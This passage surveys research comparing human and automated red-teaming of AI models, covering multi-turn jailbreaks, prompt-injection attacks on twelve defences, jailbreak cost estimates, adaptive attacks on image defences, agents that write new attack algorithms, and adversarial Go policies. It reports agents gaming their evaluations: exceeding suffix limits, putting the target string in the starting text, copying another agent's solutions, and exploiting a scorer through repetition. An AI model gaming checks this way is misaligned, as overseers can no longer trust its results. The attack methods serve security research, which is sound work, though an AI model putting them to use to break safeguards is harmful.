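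Other experiments give mixed evidence on how much multiple turns matter. *M2S* (2025) converted the human conversations collected by Li and colleagues into single messages, using fixed formats such as numbered lists, and reports that the attacks remained effective. If so, the red-teamers may have needed several turns to discover an attack but not to deliver it. But *MultiBreak* (2026) compared single messages and conversations with the same harmful aims, and found that the conversations exposed more failures.

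Reading the target's replies can matter more than the number of turns. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) tested a defence against both the recorded human conversations and X-Teaming. X-Teaming was harder to defend against, which the paper attributes to its ability to adapt. Even an improved version of the defence scored only 0.45 to 0.55 out of 1 for harmlessness. A recorded conversation can't adapt when the model refuses, so withstanding one doesn't show that a defence would withstand the person who wrote it. But programs can do well without reading replies. The attacker in *SEMA* (2026) writes the whole conversation in advance, and its success rate rises steadily with more attempts.

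The survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) lists several more automated attacks of this kind, including RACE, Tempest and Siren. Their published success rates are difficult to rank. In *MT-JailBench* (2026), Zhang, Wei and colleagues ran five conversational attacks, including Crescendo and X-Teaming, on 159 harmful requests under the same limits on turns, retries and strategies. The attacks' ranking changed substantially when these limits changed, and again when a different automated judge decided what counted as a success. The researchers then combined the best parts of Crescendo and X-Teaming into a new attack that beat both on 19 of 21 models.

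Zhang and colleagues point out that a success rate depends partly on how much searching the attacker was allowed to do. This also applies to people, since a limit of 30 minutes per request restricts their search. Li and colleagues note that a real criminal could take longer.

### Twelve defences and 29 shared scenarios

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. For each defence, they chose the method they thought most likely to work. They relied mostly on two automated methods, neither of which uses gradients of the target model.

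The first was *reinforcement learning*, in which a program improves by trial and error. A language model writes an attack, receives the target's response and a score, and revises the attack, over five rounds. After 32 such sessions on a case, the program adjusts the attacking model's weights to make high-scoring attacks more likely. The second was an evolutionary search. It stores earlier attacks and gives some of them, with their scores, to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which writes eight new versions. Another model rates each result from 1 to 10.

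| How the defence works | Defence | Attack | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds protective instructions | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Search | Above 95% |
| Adds protective instructions | RPO | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Adds protective instructions | RPO | GCG | 96% |
| Trains the model on attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| Trains the model on attacks | MetaSecAlign | Search | 96% |
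| Filters text with a second model | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Search | Above 90% |
| Filters text with a second model | PIGuard | Search | 71% |
| Runs a hidden check for hijacking | MELON | Search | 76%, or 95% if told how the defence works |
| Runs a hidden check for hijacking | Data Sentinel | Reinforcement learning | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |

The study includes GCG only once, against RPO, where it did almost as well as reinforcement learning. No people attacked that defence, so the study doesn't directly compare people with a gradient attack.

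The human attackers took part in an online competition with more than 500 entrants and $20,000 in prizes. They tried to hijack AI agents by prompt injection in AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where agents handle messages, files and travel bookings. Entrants didn't know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence. They produced 265 successful attacks against the Spotlighting defence, 178 against Prompt Sandwiching and 69 against MELON.

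In 29 scenarios, each a particular combination of task, model and defence, the researchers had results from both the competition and the evolutionary search:

| Attacker | Scenarios solved |
|---|---|
| All participants together | 100% |
| Best individual who tried all 29 | 75% |
| Search, one run of up to 800 queries | 69% |
| The two others who tried all 29 | Fewer than the search |

The search solved 20 of the 29 scenarios, and the best individual solved about 22. That lead is too small to show that even this person was reliably better than the search. The three people who tried all 29 were unusually persistent, since most participants tried only some. A typical participant would probably have done worse than the search, although the participants as a group did much better.

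The search usually succeeded quickly or not at all. In a larger test, with 80 cases for most combinations of model and defence, the median successful attack took 13 to 110 queries, depending on the combination, and progress mostly stopped after 100 to 200 queries. Success also depended heavily on the model. Without any added defence, the search succeeded in all cases against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 75% of cases against GPT-5 Mini. With Spotlighting, the success rate fell to 47% against GPT-5 Mini but only to 99% against Gemini.

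### Why the percentages are hard to compare

Treating all participants as one attacker raises the human score. Suppose that each of 100 people has a 5% chance of solving a scenario, and that they work independently. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 99.4%.

A defender facing the whole internet should worry about this figure. It says little about how a single person compares with a program.

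The search ran only once per scenario. If a run has a 30% chance of solving a hard scenario, ten independent runs would have a 97% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of solving it at least once. Nasr and colleagues think repeated runs would help considerably, because results varied a lot between runs. They did not test how many of the nine unsolved scenarios repeated runs would have solved.

The success rate per submission can understate what skilled attackers can do, because it includes attempts by beginners and repeated submissions of the same text. Against MELON, between 0.0% and 2.4% of submissions worked, depending on the model. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate was higher with the PromptGuard filter (23.8%) than without it (9.3%). A filter that can only block text doesn't make an attack easier, so the difference probably reflects who took part and what they had already learned. The competition ran each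 scenario both with and without the defence, and participants may have reused attacks that had worked on the undefended version.

The competition paid $8,000 to the overall winner and $200 for the shortest successful text in each challenge. This gave people a reason to continue after their first success, while the automated search needed only one. A submission counted only if the agent also completed its user's original task, which the search could ignore. Nasr and colleagues removed this requirement when they compared the two sides, but the participants had been working towards the harder goal.

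The search also sometimes had more information than the participants. Against the filters, it received the filter's confidence score after each attempt, whereas participants were not told that a filter might be present. Knowing about the defence can make a large difference, as the rise from 76% to 95% against MELON shows.

The number of queries isn't a neutral measure either. The participants together needed fewer than the search, but a person takes minutes to think of each query, while a program takes very little time. Participants also put more effort into some scenarios than others. Nasr and colleagues suggest a fairer test would have everyone make the same number of attempts at each scenario.

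One of the programs also exploited its scorer when attacking StruQ. The attacking model raised its score by repeating a phrase many times, which worked because language models tend to continue repetitions. The higher score was not evidence about the defence. The researchers checked all the attacks by hand to make sure that none relied on such flaws. The competition's automatic check also failed sometimes, so human judges ruled on appeals. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) notes that red-teaming has no standard definition of success, and argues that automation should support human judgement instead of replacing it.

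Nasr and colleagues also cite earlier public contests, including HackAPrompt and the online game Tensor Trust, to support their view that experts routinely outperform automated attacks. A contest with only human attackers can prove that a defence is breakable, but researchers have to run an automated attack on the same tasks to find out whether it would have broken the defence too.

### A platform where automation did better

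*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict the competition's result. It covers 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on Crucible, a public platform run by the security company Dreadnode. The platform's 30 language-model challenges included extracting a secret from a chatbot and getting an agent to reveal a hidden database table. Users could type into a chat window or write a program to send messages. They had no access to the models' weights, so again neither people nor programs could compute the target's gradient.

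The unit of counting was one user's work on one challenge, however many attempts it took. Users who automated at least part of their work solved 69.5% of the challenges they tried, compared with 47.6% for those who worked only by hand. Only about 5% of cases involved automation:

| Approach | Cases | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated | 160 | 76.9% |
| Partly automated, partly by hand | 187 | 63.1% |
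| By hand only | About 6,300 | 47.6% |

Users chose for themselves whether to attack manually or write a program. Those who can write an attack program may be more skilled attackers, and those who do are probably more determined. Many users tried a challenge briefly and left. Mulla and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty also influenced the choice, because nobody needs a program for a challenge they can solve in a few minutes.

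Comparing users within the same challenge partly solves this last problem. Automation had the higher success rate in 25 of the 30 challenges. In two of them, nobody succeeded by hand, while about half of those who used automation did. But several challenges had only a handful of automated cases, and the comparison can't correct for differences in skill.

The way the researchers identified automation may also have widened the gap. They had to infer it from behaviour, so they first labelled any session with ten or fewer messages as manual and any with more than 1,000 as automated. A trained classifier and two language models then helped to label the rest. Under these rules, a user who gave up after three messages counted as a manual failure, and a program that failed just as quickly would have too.

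Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, and manual sessions averaged eight. About 2% of messages on the whole platform succeeded. If each message had an independent 2% chance of success, a session of eight attempts would succeed at least once 15% of the time, and a session of 472 would almost always succeed. Real attempts are far from independent, since people learn from failures and a program may repeat the same mistake. Still, the automated sessions' lead of 22 percentage points is modest for 59 times as many attempts. People who solved a challenge by hand were also faster, taking a median of 1.5 minutes compared with 11.6 for automated solutions, although the easy challenges account for part of this difference.

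The Crucible and AgentDojo competition results measure different kinds of automation. On Crucible, a person designed a program for a particular challenge and could change it after seeing it fail. In the competition, automation meant running one general search method on every scenario, with nobody tailoring it to a scenario or revising it after failures. Both results are consistent with the view that people are good at choosing what to try and programs are good at trying it hundreds of times. Mulla and colleagues recommend dividing the work this way, but their data do not establish that it helps. Users who combined manual and automated attacks did worse than those who automated everything, perhaps because people mixed methods on challenges they found difficult.

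### What does a successful attack cost?

Effort is one way to compare attackers who make very different numbers of attempts. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from the UK's AI Security Institute, measured it as the time needed to find a jailbreak. For some models, this rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. Jailbreaks for biological weapons requests took about five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful requests. The institute still broke every system it tested, so the success rate alone would not have shown the improvement.

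FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, estimated the cost in dollars. In its *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested leading models in July 2026 with requests about cyberattacks and about chemical, biological, nuclear and explosive weapons. They started from 67 known jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums. These can be combined in more than 100 million ways. A program drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer specified another 500 by hand.

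The program then ran all 1,500 combinations on each model. It first tried each one on eight requests from each subject area, and continued with larger sets only if at least half succeeded. A combination counted as a *universal jailbreak* if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in one area.

| Model | Random combinations that were universal | The expert's combinations that were universal |
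|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 | 385 of 500 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 | 231 of 500 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 |

Since the expert's set was half as large, each combination in it was about 12 times as likely to succeed on Grok and about 26 times as likely on Gemini. This is the clearest recent evidence that human experience makes an automated attack more efficient. But the expert chose the combinations in advance, from knowledge of what usually works, and did not revise them in response to a particular model. A program did the rest. In the terms used for image attacks, the expert was a designer. The automated search used for comparison was also very weak, because it drew combinations blindly and did not use earlier results to guide later choices.

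The expert found more failures, but in the same places as the random set. Across the ten combinations of the two weaker models and five subject areas, the success rates of the two sets had a rank correlation of 0.93. Timm and colleagues conclude that expertise made attacks on known weak points more effective but did not uncover different kinds of weakness. However, the design made new kinds unlikely because both sets used the same 67 techniques. A person's greatest advantage might be in inventing techniques, and people had already done that work before the test began.

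The dollar estimates apply only to the random search. One method divides the money spent on queries by the number of universal jailbreaks found. This gives $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. The other method imagines an attacker who tests combinations one at a time and stops at the first reliable success:

cost = c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × N × R.

Here c is the price of a query and s is the share of combinations that pass the first test on eight requests. Those that pass go on to 103 requests in total, enough to confirm that they are reliable. N is the number of combinations the attacker expects to try, and R is a correction for successes that are near-copies of one another. If a query costs two cents, a tenth of the combinations pass the first test, N is 50 and R is 2, the cost is

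$0.02 × 17.5 × 50 × 2 = $35.

Without the first test, every combination would need 103 queries and the cost would be $206.

The estimated cost of breaking a model's safeguards depends heavily on the method. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, puts the cost of breaking Grok's safeguards against cyberattacks at $24, while a second method puts it at $206. The models ranked in the same order under every setting the researchers tried, so the estimates are more useful for comparing models than as prices.

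The costs for both methods exclude the expert's pay and the work of collecting the 67 techniques, so it is hard to say when human guidance is worth its cost. If the expert's advantage reduced query costs in proportion, it would save about $53 on Grok and $267 on Gemini, probably less than a day's pay for an experienced red-teamer. The same advantage would easily pay for itself on a model that costs thousands of dollars to break by random search.

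Scoring errors probably did not create the gap between the models. Three automated judges had to agree before a response counted as harmful. People checked 600 responses and found that the judges had wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless ones and missed 23.6% of the harmful ones, so the true number of successful attacks was probably higher than reported.

Neither set produced a universal jailbreak against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and the researchers estimated that finding one by random search would cost more than $14,000. They left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, including GCG, because running them on so many requests would have been too expensive. They note that such attacks can be particularly effective where fixed ones stop making progress. A comparison of people and programs on these two models would have to allow both to adapt.

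## Can a program do what the human attacker does?

Programs can now do much of the work of a human attack designer, who studies a defence and writes a program to attack it. They can choose, combine and tune methods, including gradient attacks, and in some tests the resulting attacks beat every earlier method. But they work mainly with ideas already published by people, and people still have to define success and check for cheating.

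### How experts broke thirteen defences

By 2020, most researchers who proposed a defence for image classifiers also tested it with an adaptive attack. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) showed that thirteen recent defences chosen from leading conferences were all weaker than their designers had reported. Almost all of those designers had tried adaptive attacks of their own, so an attack designed by a person is not necessarily strong. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

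Tramèr and colleagues worked through each defence in roughly the same way:

1. Read the paper and the code, and guess which part of the defence is weak.
2. Write a loss that rises only as the attack gets closer to success.
3. Choose a method to raise that loss, usually PGD.
4. If the attack fails, find out why and make a better guess.

No single attack would have worked on all thirteen defences. One defence deliberately made the loss so jagged that the gradient at any one point was useless. The researchers averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly altered copies of the image at each of 100 steps, and accuracy fell from a reported 50% to 0.16%. Another defence combined four scores, but only one had much effect on the answer, and PGD on that score alone reduced accuracy to below 5%. Some defences held up better. For example, the stronger version of a group of adversarially trained detectors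 kept 37% accuracy, down from a reported 55%.

### What the experts noticed about one detector

One of the thirteen, from a 2019 paper called *The Odds are Odd*, detects adversarial examples by adding random noise to the image. Let m(x) be the model's lead for image x, meaning the logit of the label it chose minus the logit of a rival label. The detector computes

D = m(x) − the average of m(x + noise)

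and rejects the image if D is above a threshold. D is therefore the part of the lead that noise removes. With invented numbers and a threshold of 3, it works like this:

| Image | Lead without noise | Average lead with noise | D | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photograph | 8 | 7 | 1 | Accepted |
| Adversarial example from PGD | 30 | 12 | 18 | Rejected |
| Smallest successful perturbation | 0.5 | −6 | 6.5 | Rejected |
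| Example matched to an ordinary photograph | 8 | 6 | 2 | Accepted |

PGD fails because it keeps raising the loss after the model misclassifies the image. The model ends up far more confident than it is about ordinary photographs, and noise removes much of that confidence. An attack that looks for the smallest successful perturbation fails because its images lie just across the decision boundary, and noise pushes them back. The detector's designers also tried averaging over the noise, but PGD still made the model overconfident.

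Tramèr and colleagues realised that the altered image had to behave like an ordinary photograph in both respects. They picked an unaltered photograph x_t from another class and used PGD to minimise

‖Z(x′) − Z(x_t)‖²,

where Z is the full list of logits. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255, the designers had reported that the detector caught 71.4% of attacks. The new attack fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught only 17% of the images with one source of noise and 10% with ten. When the researchers also averaged the new loss over the noise, it caught none.

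The search was still an ordinary gradient attack. It had lacked the right goal, and more PGD steps would not have fixed that. Another team independently found a very similar attack, so the insight did not depend on one group of experts.

Experience also helped the researchers recognise results that looked wrong. In the published evaluation of a similar detector, PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with one loss and more than 32% with another, although these losses usually give results within a few points of each other. The researchers read the code and found that its version of PGD did not take the sign of the gradient. The detector used the same version of PGD in its own check, so the omission had probably weakened the defence as well as the attack.

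Tramèr and colleagues concluded that people must design adaptive attacks by hand, and that no automated tool could evaluate every defence. AutoAttack had only partly broken two of the defences that they broke completely. They also pointed out that for any given attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. This is a good argument against relying on a fixed attack, but it does not rule out a program that examines the defence and then designs an attack for it.

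### Searching a menu of known parts

A year later, Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, described such a program, A³. They studied existing adaptive attacks and compiled a menu of their parts:

- attack algorithms and their settings;
- changes to the network that make it easier to attack, such as removing a layer that obscures the gradient;
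- losses, including the matching loss that had defeated the noise detector.

The program first looks for a helpful change to the network and then builds a sequence of three attacks. To choose each attack, it tries 64 candidates on 100 images, the best 16 on 200 images and the best four on 400. Each choice takes 11,200 single-image attacks, compared with 25,600 if it tried all 64 candidates on 400 images. Each later attack only has to handle the images that the earlier ones failed to break.

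Yao and colleagues tested 24 defended models. On ten of them, A³ found errors on at least 3% more of the images than AutoAttack did, and on one it found errors on 50.8% more. On five leading adversarially trained models from RobustBench, the two were almost equal. Three of the 24 also allow a comparison with attacks that people had designed. The table gives the accuracy that remained, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack:

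| Defence | AutoAttack | Attack designed by people | A³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector by Stutz and colleagues | 77.64% | 31.6% | 39.54%, or 26.87% with eight attacks in sequence |
| Jagged loss with adversarial training | 5.40% | 0.16% | 2.31% |
| Detector whose PGD lacked the sign step | 6.25% | 0% | 3.07% |

For the jagged loss, Yao and colleagues removed the known working method from A³'s options to test whether the program could find a substitute, and it largely did. The experts had got past the last detector by making a highly confident adversarial example and moving it back towards the original until the detector accepted it. A³ did not have this option and chose a weak version of PGD instead, which got past the detector because it did not make the model overconfident.

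A³, which only combined known parts, came close to the experts' results on two defences and beat the published attack on the third when it had more attempts. However, Yao and colleagues call their menu "inherently incomplete" and expect people to go on designing new kinds of attack, which A³ cannot use until somebody adds them to the menu.

### Can a language model break a defence on its own?

A language model that writes code doesn't need a preset list of attacks to choose from. Carlini and Tramèr, who had helped to break the thirteen defences by hand, later helped to build *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether such models can do the same job. It gives AI agents the code of 75 image defences, with 1,000 images to alter for each and a limit on the size of the changes. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy falls below half of its normal value.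 Twenty-four of the defences come from a course on attacking defences and have clean code written for students. The other 51 have research code, which is often messy and poorly documented.

In the latest published scores, from July 2025, a combination of agents broke 87% of the course exercises but only 37% of the real defences. Claude Opus 4, the best single model named, broke 79% of the exercises and 30% of the real defences. The older Claude Sonnet 3.5 broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the real defences.

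An earlier version of *AutoAdvExBench*, which Carlini, Rando and colleagues released in March 2025, shows where agents got stuck. The researchers divided the job into four steps and counted how many of the 51 real defences Claude Sonnet 3.7 got through at each one:

| Step | Defences |
|---|---|
| Run the defended model correctly | 31 |
| Make it differentiable | 22 |
| Cause errors with FGSM | 13 |
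| Break it with PGD | 11 |

Half of the 40 failures came at the first step, which requires software skills more than insight into the defence. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the models kept calling functions that the old version did not have. The agents also failed at the part that experts do best. When a defence obscured its gradients, Sonnet 3.7 could follow the misleading gradient but never worked out how to repair it. Adding a published attack on the defence to the model's instructions did not help significantly.

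No people attempted the same 75 defences, and some of the 75 may be unbreakable by this standard. AutoAttack, for example, leaves Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network with slightly more than half of its normal accuracy. Experts might therefore fail on some defences too, so a score of 37% could be closer to theirs than it seems. The scores are also old, and newer models would probably do much better, especially at the software steps.

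### Agents that write new gradient attacks

By 2026, agents could improve on the best gradient attacks on language models. In *Claudini*, agents wrote algorithms of the same general kind as GCG to search for jailbreaks, rather than writing the jailbreaks themselves. The resulting attacks outperformed 33 earlier methods. Each agent started with the code and results of the earlier methods. It proposed a new algorithm, ran it with a fixed amount of computation, studied the result and tried again, often for 100 rounds.

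In the test on a safeguard model, the agent developed its algorithm on a single harmful request, and the researchers tested it on 40 others. The best earlier attack reached a lower loss than the agent's algorithm on the original request (0.02 against 0.13), but its loss on the new requests was about four times that of the agent's algorithm. An earlier abstract of *Claudini* gave success rates of up to 40% for the agent and at most 10% for existing methods, while the later version gives 80% and 48%. The agent leads by about 30 percentage points in both versions, but the older attacks look much stronger in the later one.

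The agents did more than adjust the settings of existing attacks. In a second experiment, they developed algorithms that made small models output random strings of tokens, a task in which an attack can't exploit the meaning of the target text. The sixth algorithm beat the best result from a standard tuning program that tried 100 settings for each of 25 earlier attacks. Algorithms from this experiment also worked, without further development, for prompt injection on a much larger model from another family.

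The results depended heavily on the library of earlier attacks. The researchers repeated the random-string experiment with agents that started with only GCG, although they could still search the internet. The table gives the lowest loss each agent reached:

| Agent | Starting with GCG only | Starting with all 33 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.12 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.03 | 1.06 |

The strongest previously published attack reached 3.78 with its usual settings and 1.70 after tuning. Starting from GCG alone, Opus beat the untuned version but not the tuned one. It did so with help from another published method it found online. GPT-5.5 mostly kept adjusting GCG's settings and made little progress.

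People also had to supervise the agents. Late in one run, Claude stopped improving its algorithm and began to exploit the evaluation, for example by using a longer suffix than the rules allowed. The researchers could see this from tests on new requests, where the apparent gains did not carry over. GPT-5.5 found that it could get an excellent score without a better algorithm by including the whole target string in the starting text. The researchers told it not to. In another run, GPT-5.5 looked up the solutions of a Claude agent working on the same computers and tried to build on them. The researchers stopped that run and restarted it from an earlier point.

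### Rewriting the attack strategy

The evolutionary search that Nasr and colleagues ran used a language model to rewrite individual attacks. Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri (2026), in *AUTORISE*, had an agent rewrite the program that generates them. This method needs no gradients or access to the target's weights. In each five-minute cycle, the agent edits the program and runs it against the target models, and three AI judges decide by majority which attempts succeeded. The agent then reads the judges' reasons, forms a hypothesis about what went wrong and plans the next edit. It keeps an edit only if the overall score has risen:

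score = 0.6 × success rate + 0.1 × (diversity + novelty + coverage of harms + coverage of targets).

To find out whether rewriting the program mattered, Gautam and colleagues ran three versions of the agent for 30 cycles each against GPT-4.1. Success rates are per attempt:

| What the agent could change | Best cycle | Average over cycles 18–30 |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical settings | 55% | 46% |
| Settings and a library of written techniques | 83% | 64% |
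| Anything in the program | 85% | 79% |

The freedom to restructure the program hardly raised the best result, but it made good results more consistent. Chance could explain part of the difference, because only one run of each version was reported and there was only one target.

The researchers also tried 200 of the successful attacks on five models the agent had not used in its search. The attacks succeeded 40% of the time on average, compared with 23% for the best of eight existing attack collections. But one of the five models, GPT-4.1 mini, is closely related to a model used in the search. Without that model, the lead falls from 17 percentage points to 8.5. This search and a second one, against better-protected models, cost $116 in total. No human red-teamers took part, so the results cannot show whether they would have done better with the same budget.

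### Do these systems invent or recombine?

Much of the evidence that these systems recombine existing methods comes from the researchers who built them. The *Claudini* team saw no fundamentally new algorithm. Most progress came from merging published attacks and adjusting their settings, and the few new ideas were mainly ways to restart a search that had got stuck. One of these, iterated local search, was already a standard optimisation technique. In AutoRISE's search against less protected models, 90% of the successful attacks came from three techniques in the program the agent started with.

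The second AutoRISE search offers some evidence of invention. Against GPT-5.4 and o4-mini, the starting techniques worked 1% to 2% of the time. The agent added one technique that disguised the request and another that surrounded it with a large amount of harmless material, and these two produced 97% of the successful attacks. Gautam and colleagues describe them as inventions, but the starting program already contained simpler techniques of both kinds, and the agent's instructions included hints for attacking well-protected models. Researchers had also published similar attacks in 2024.

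*Claudini* suggests that its set-up may have limited originality, because an agent could learn only from complete attack runs, whereas a human researcher can stop to test a small part of an idea. Two separate runs against the safeguard model produced very different algorithms, so the library did not lead the agents to a single obvious solution.

People recombine existing ideas too. Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences with well-known techniques, and attributed the defenders' mistakes to their methodology rather than a lack of tools. Their contribution was to work out why an attack was failing and what it should aim for instead. If agents can do that, they may be able to replace the designer in most cases without inventing new algorithms.

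*Claudini* and AutoRISE test only part of what a human attacker does, because the researchers gave the agents a measure of success in advance. In *The Odds are Odd*, finding the right measure was the hard part. A more demanding test would give current agents and human experts the same unbroken defence and the same amount of time, and let both choose their own loss.

### A weakness that people learned from a program

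The clearest case of a program finding a new kind of failure comes from Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, first released in 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any person. The attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned from its wins and losses. It could query KataGo's network to predict KataGo's moves, but it could not compute the network's gradients, and it was given no human tricks.

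The attacking program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though it did not play Go well by ordinary standards. It led KataGo to form a large ring of stones, which KataGo wrongly evaluated as safe, and then surrounded and captured the ring. Every move was legal, and there was no original input to perturb, so the attack was closer to an unrestricted adversarial input than to a change in pixels.

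People could understand the attack and use it themselves. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and one of the researchers, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of his games against a KataGo bot on a public server without computer help. The same strategy worked against other leading Go programs. Unlike most image perturbations, the Go attack relied on a strategy that a player could remember and adapt to each new game.
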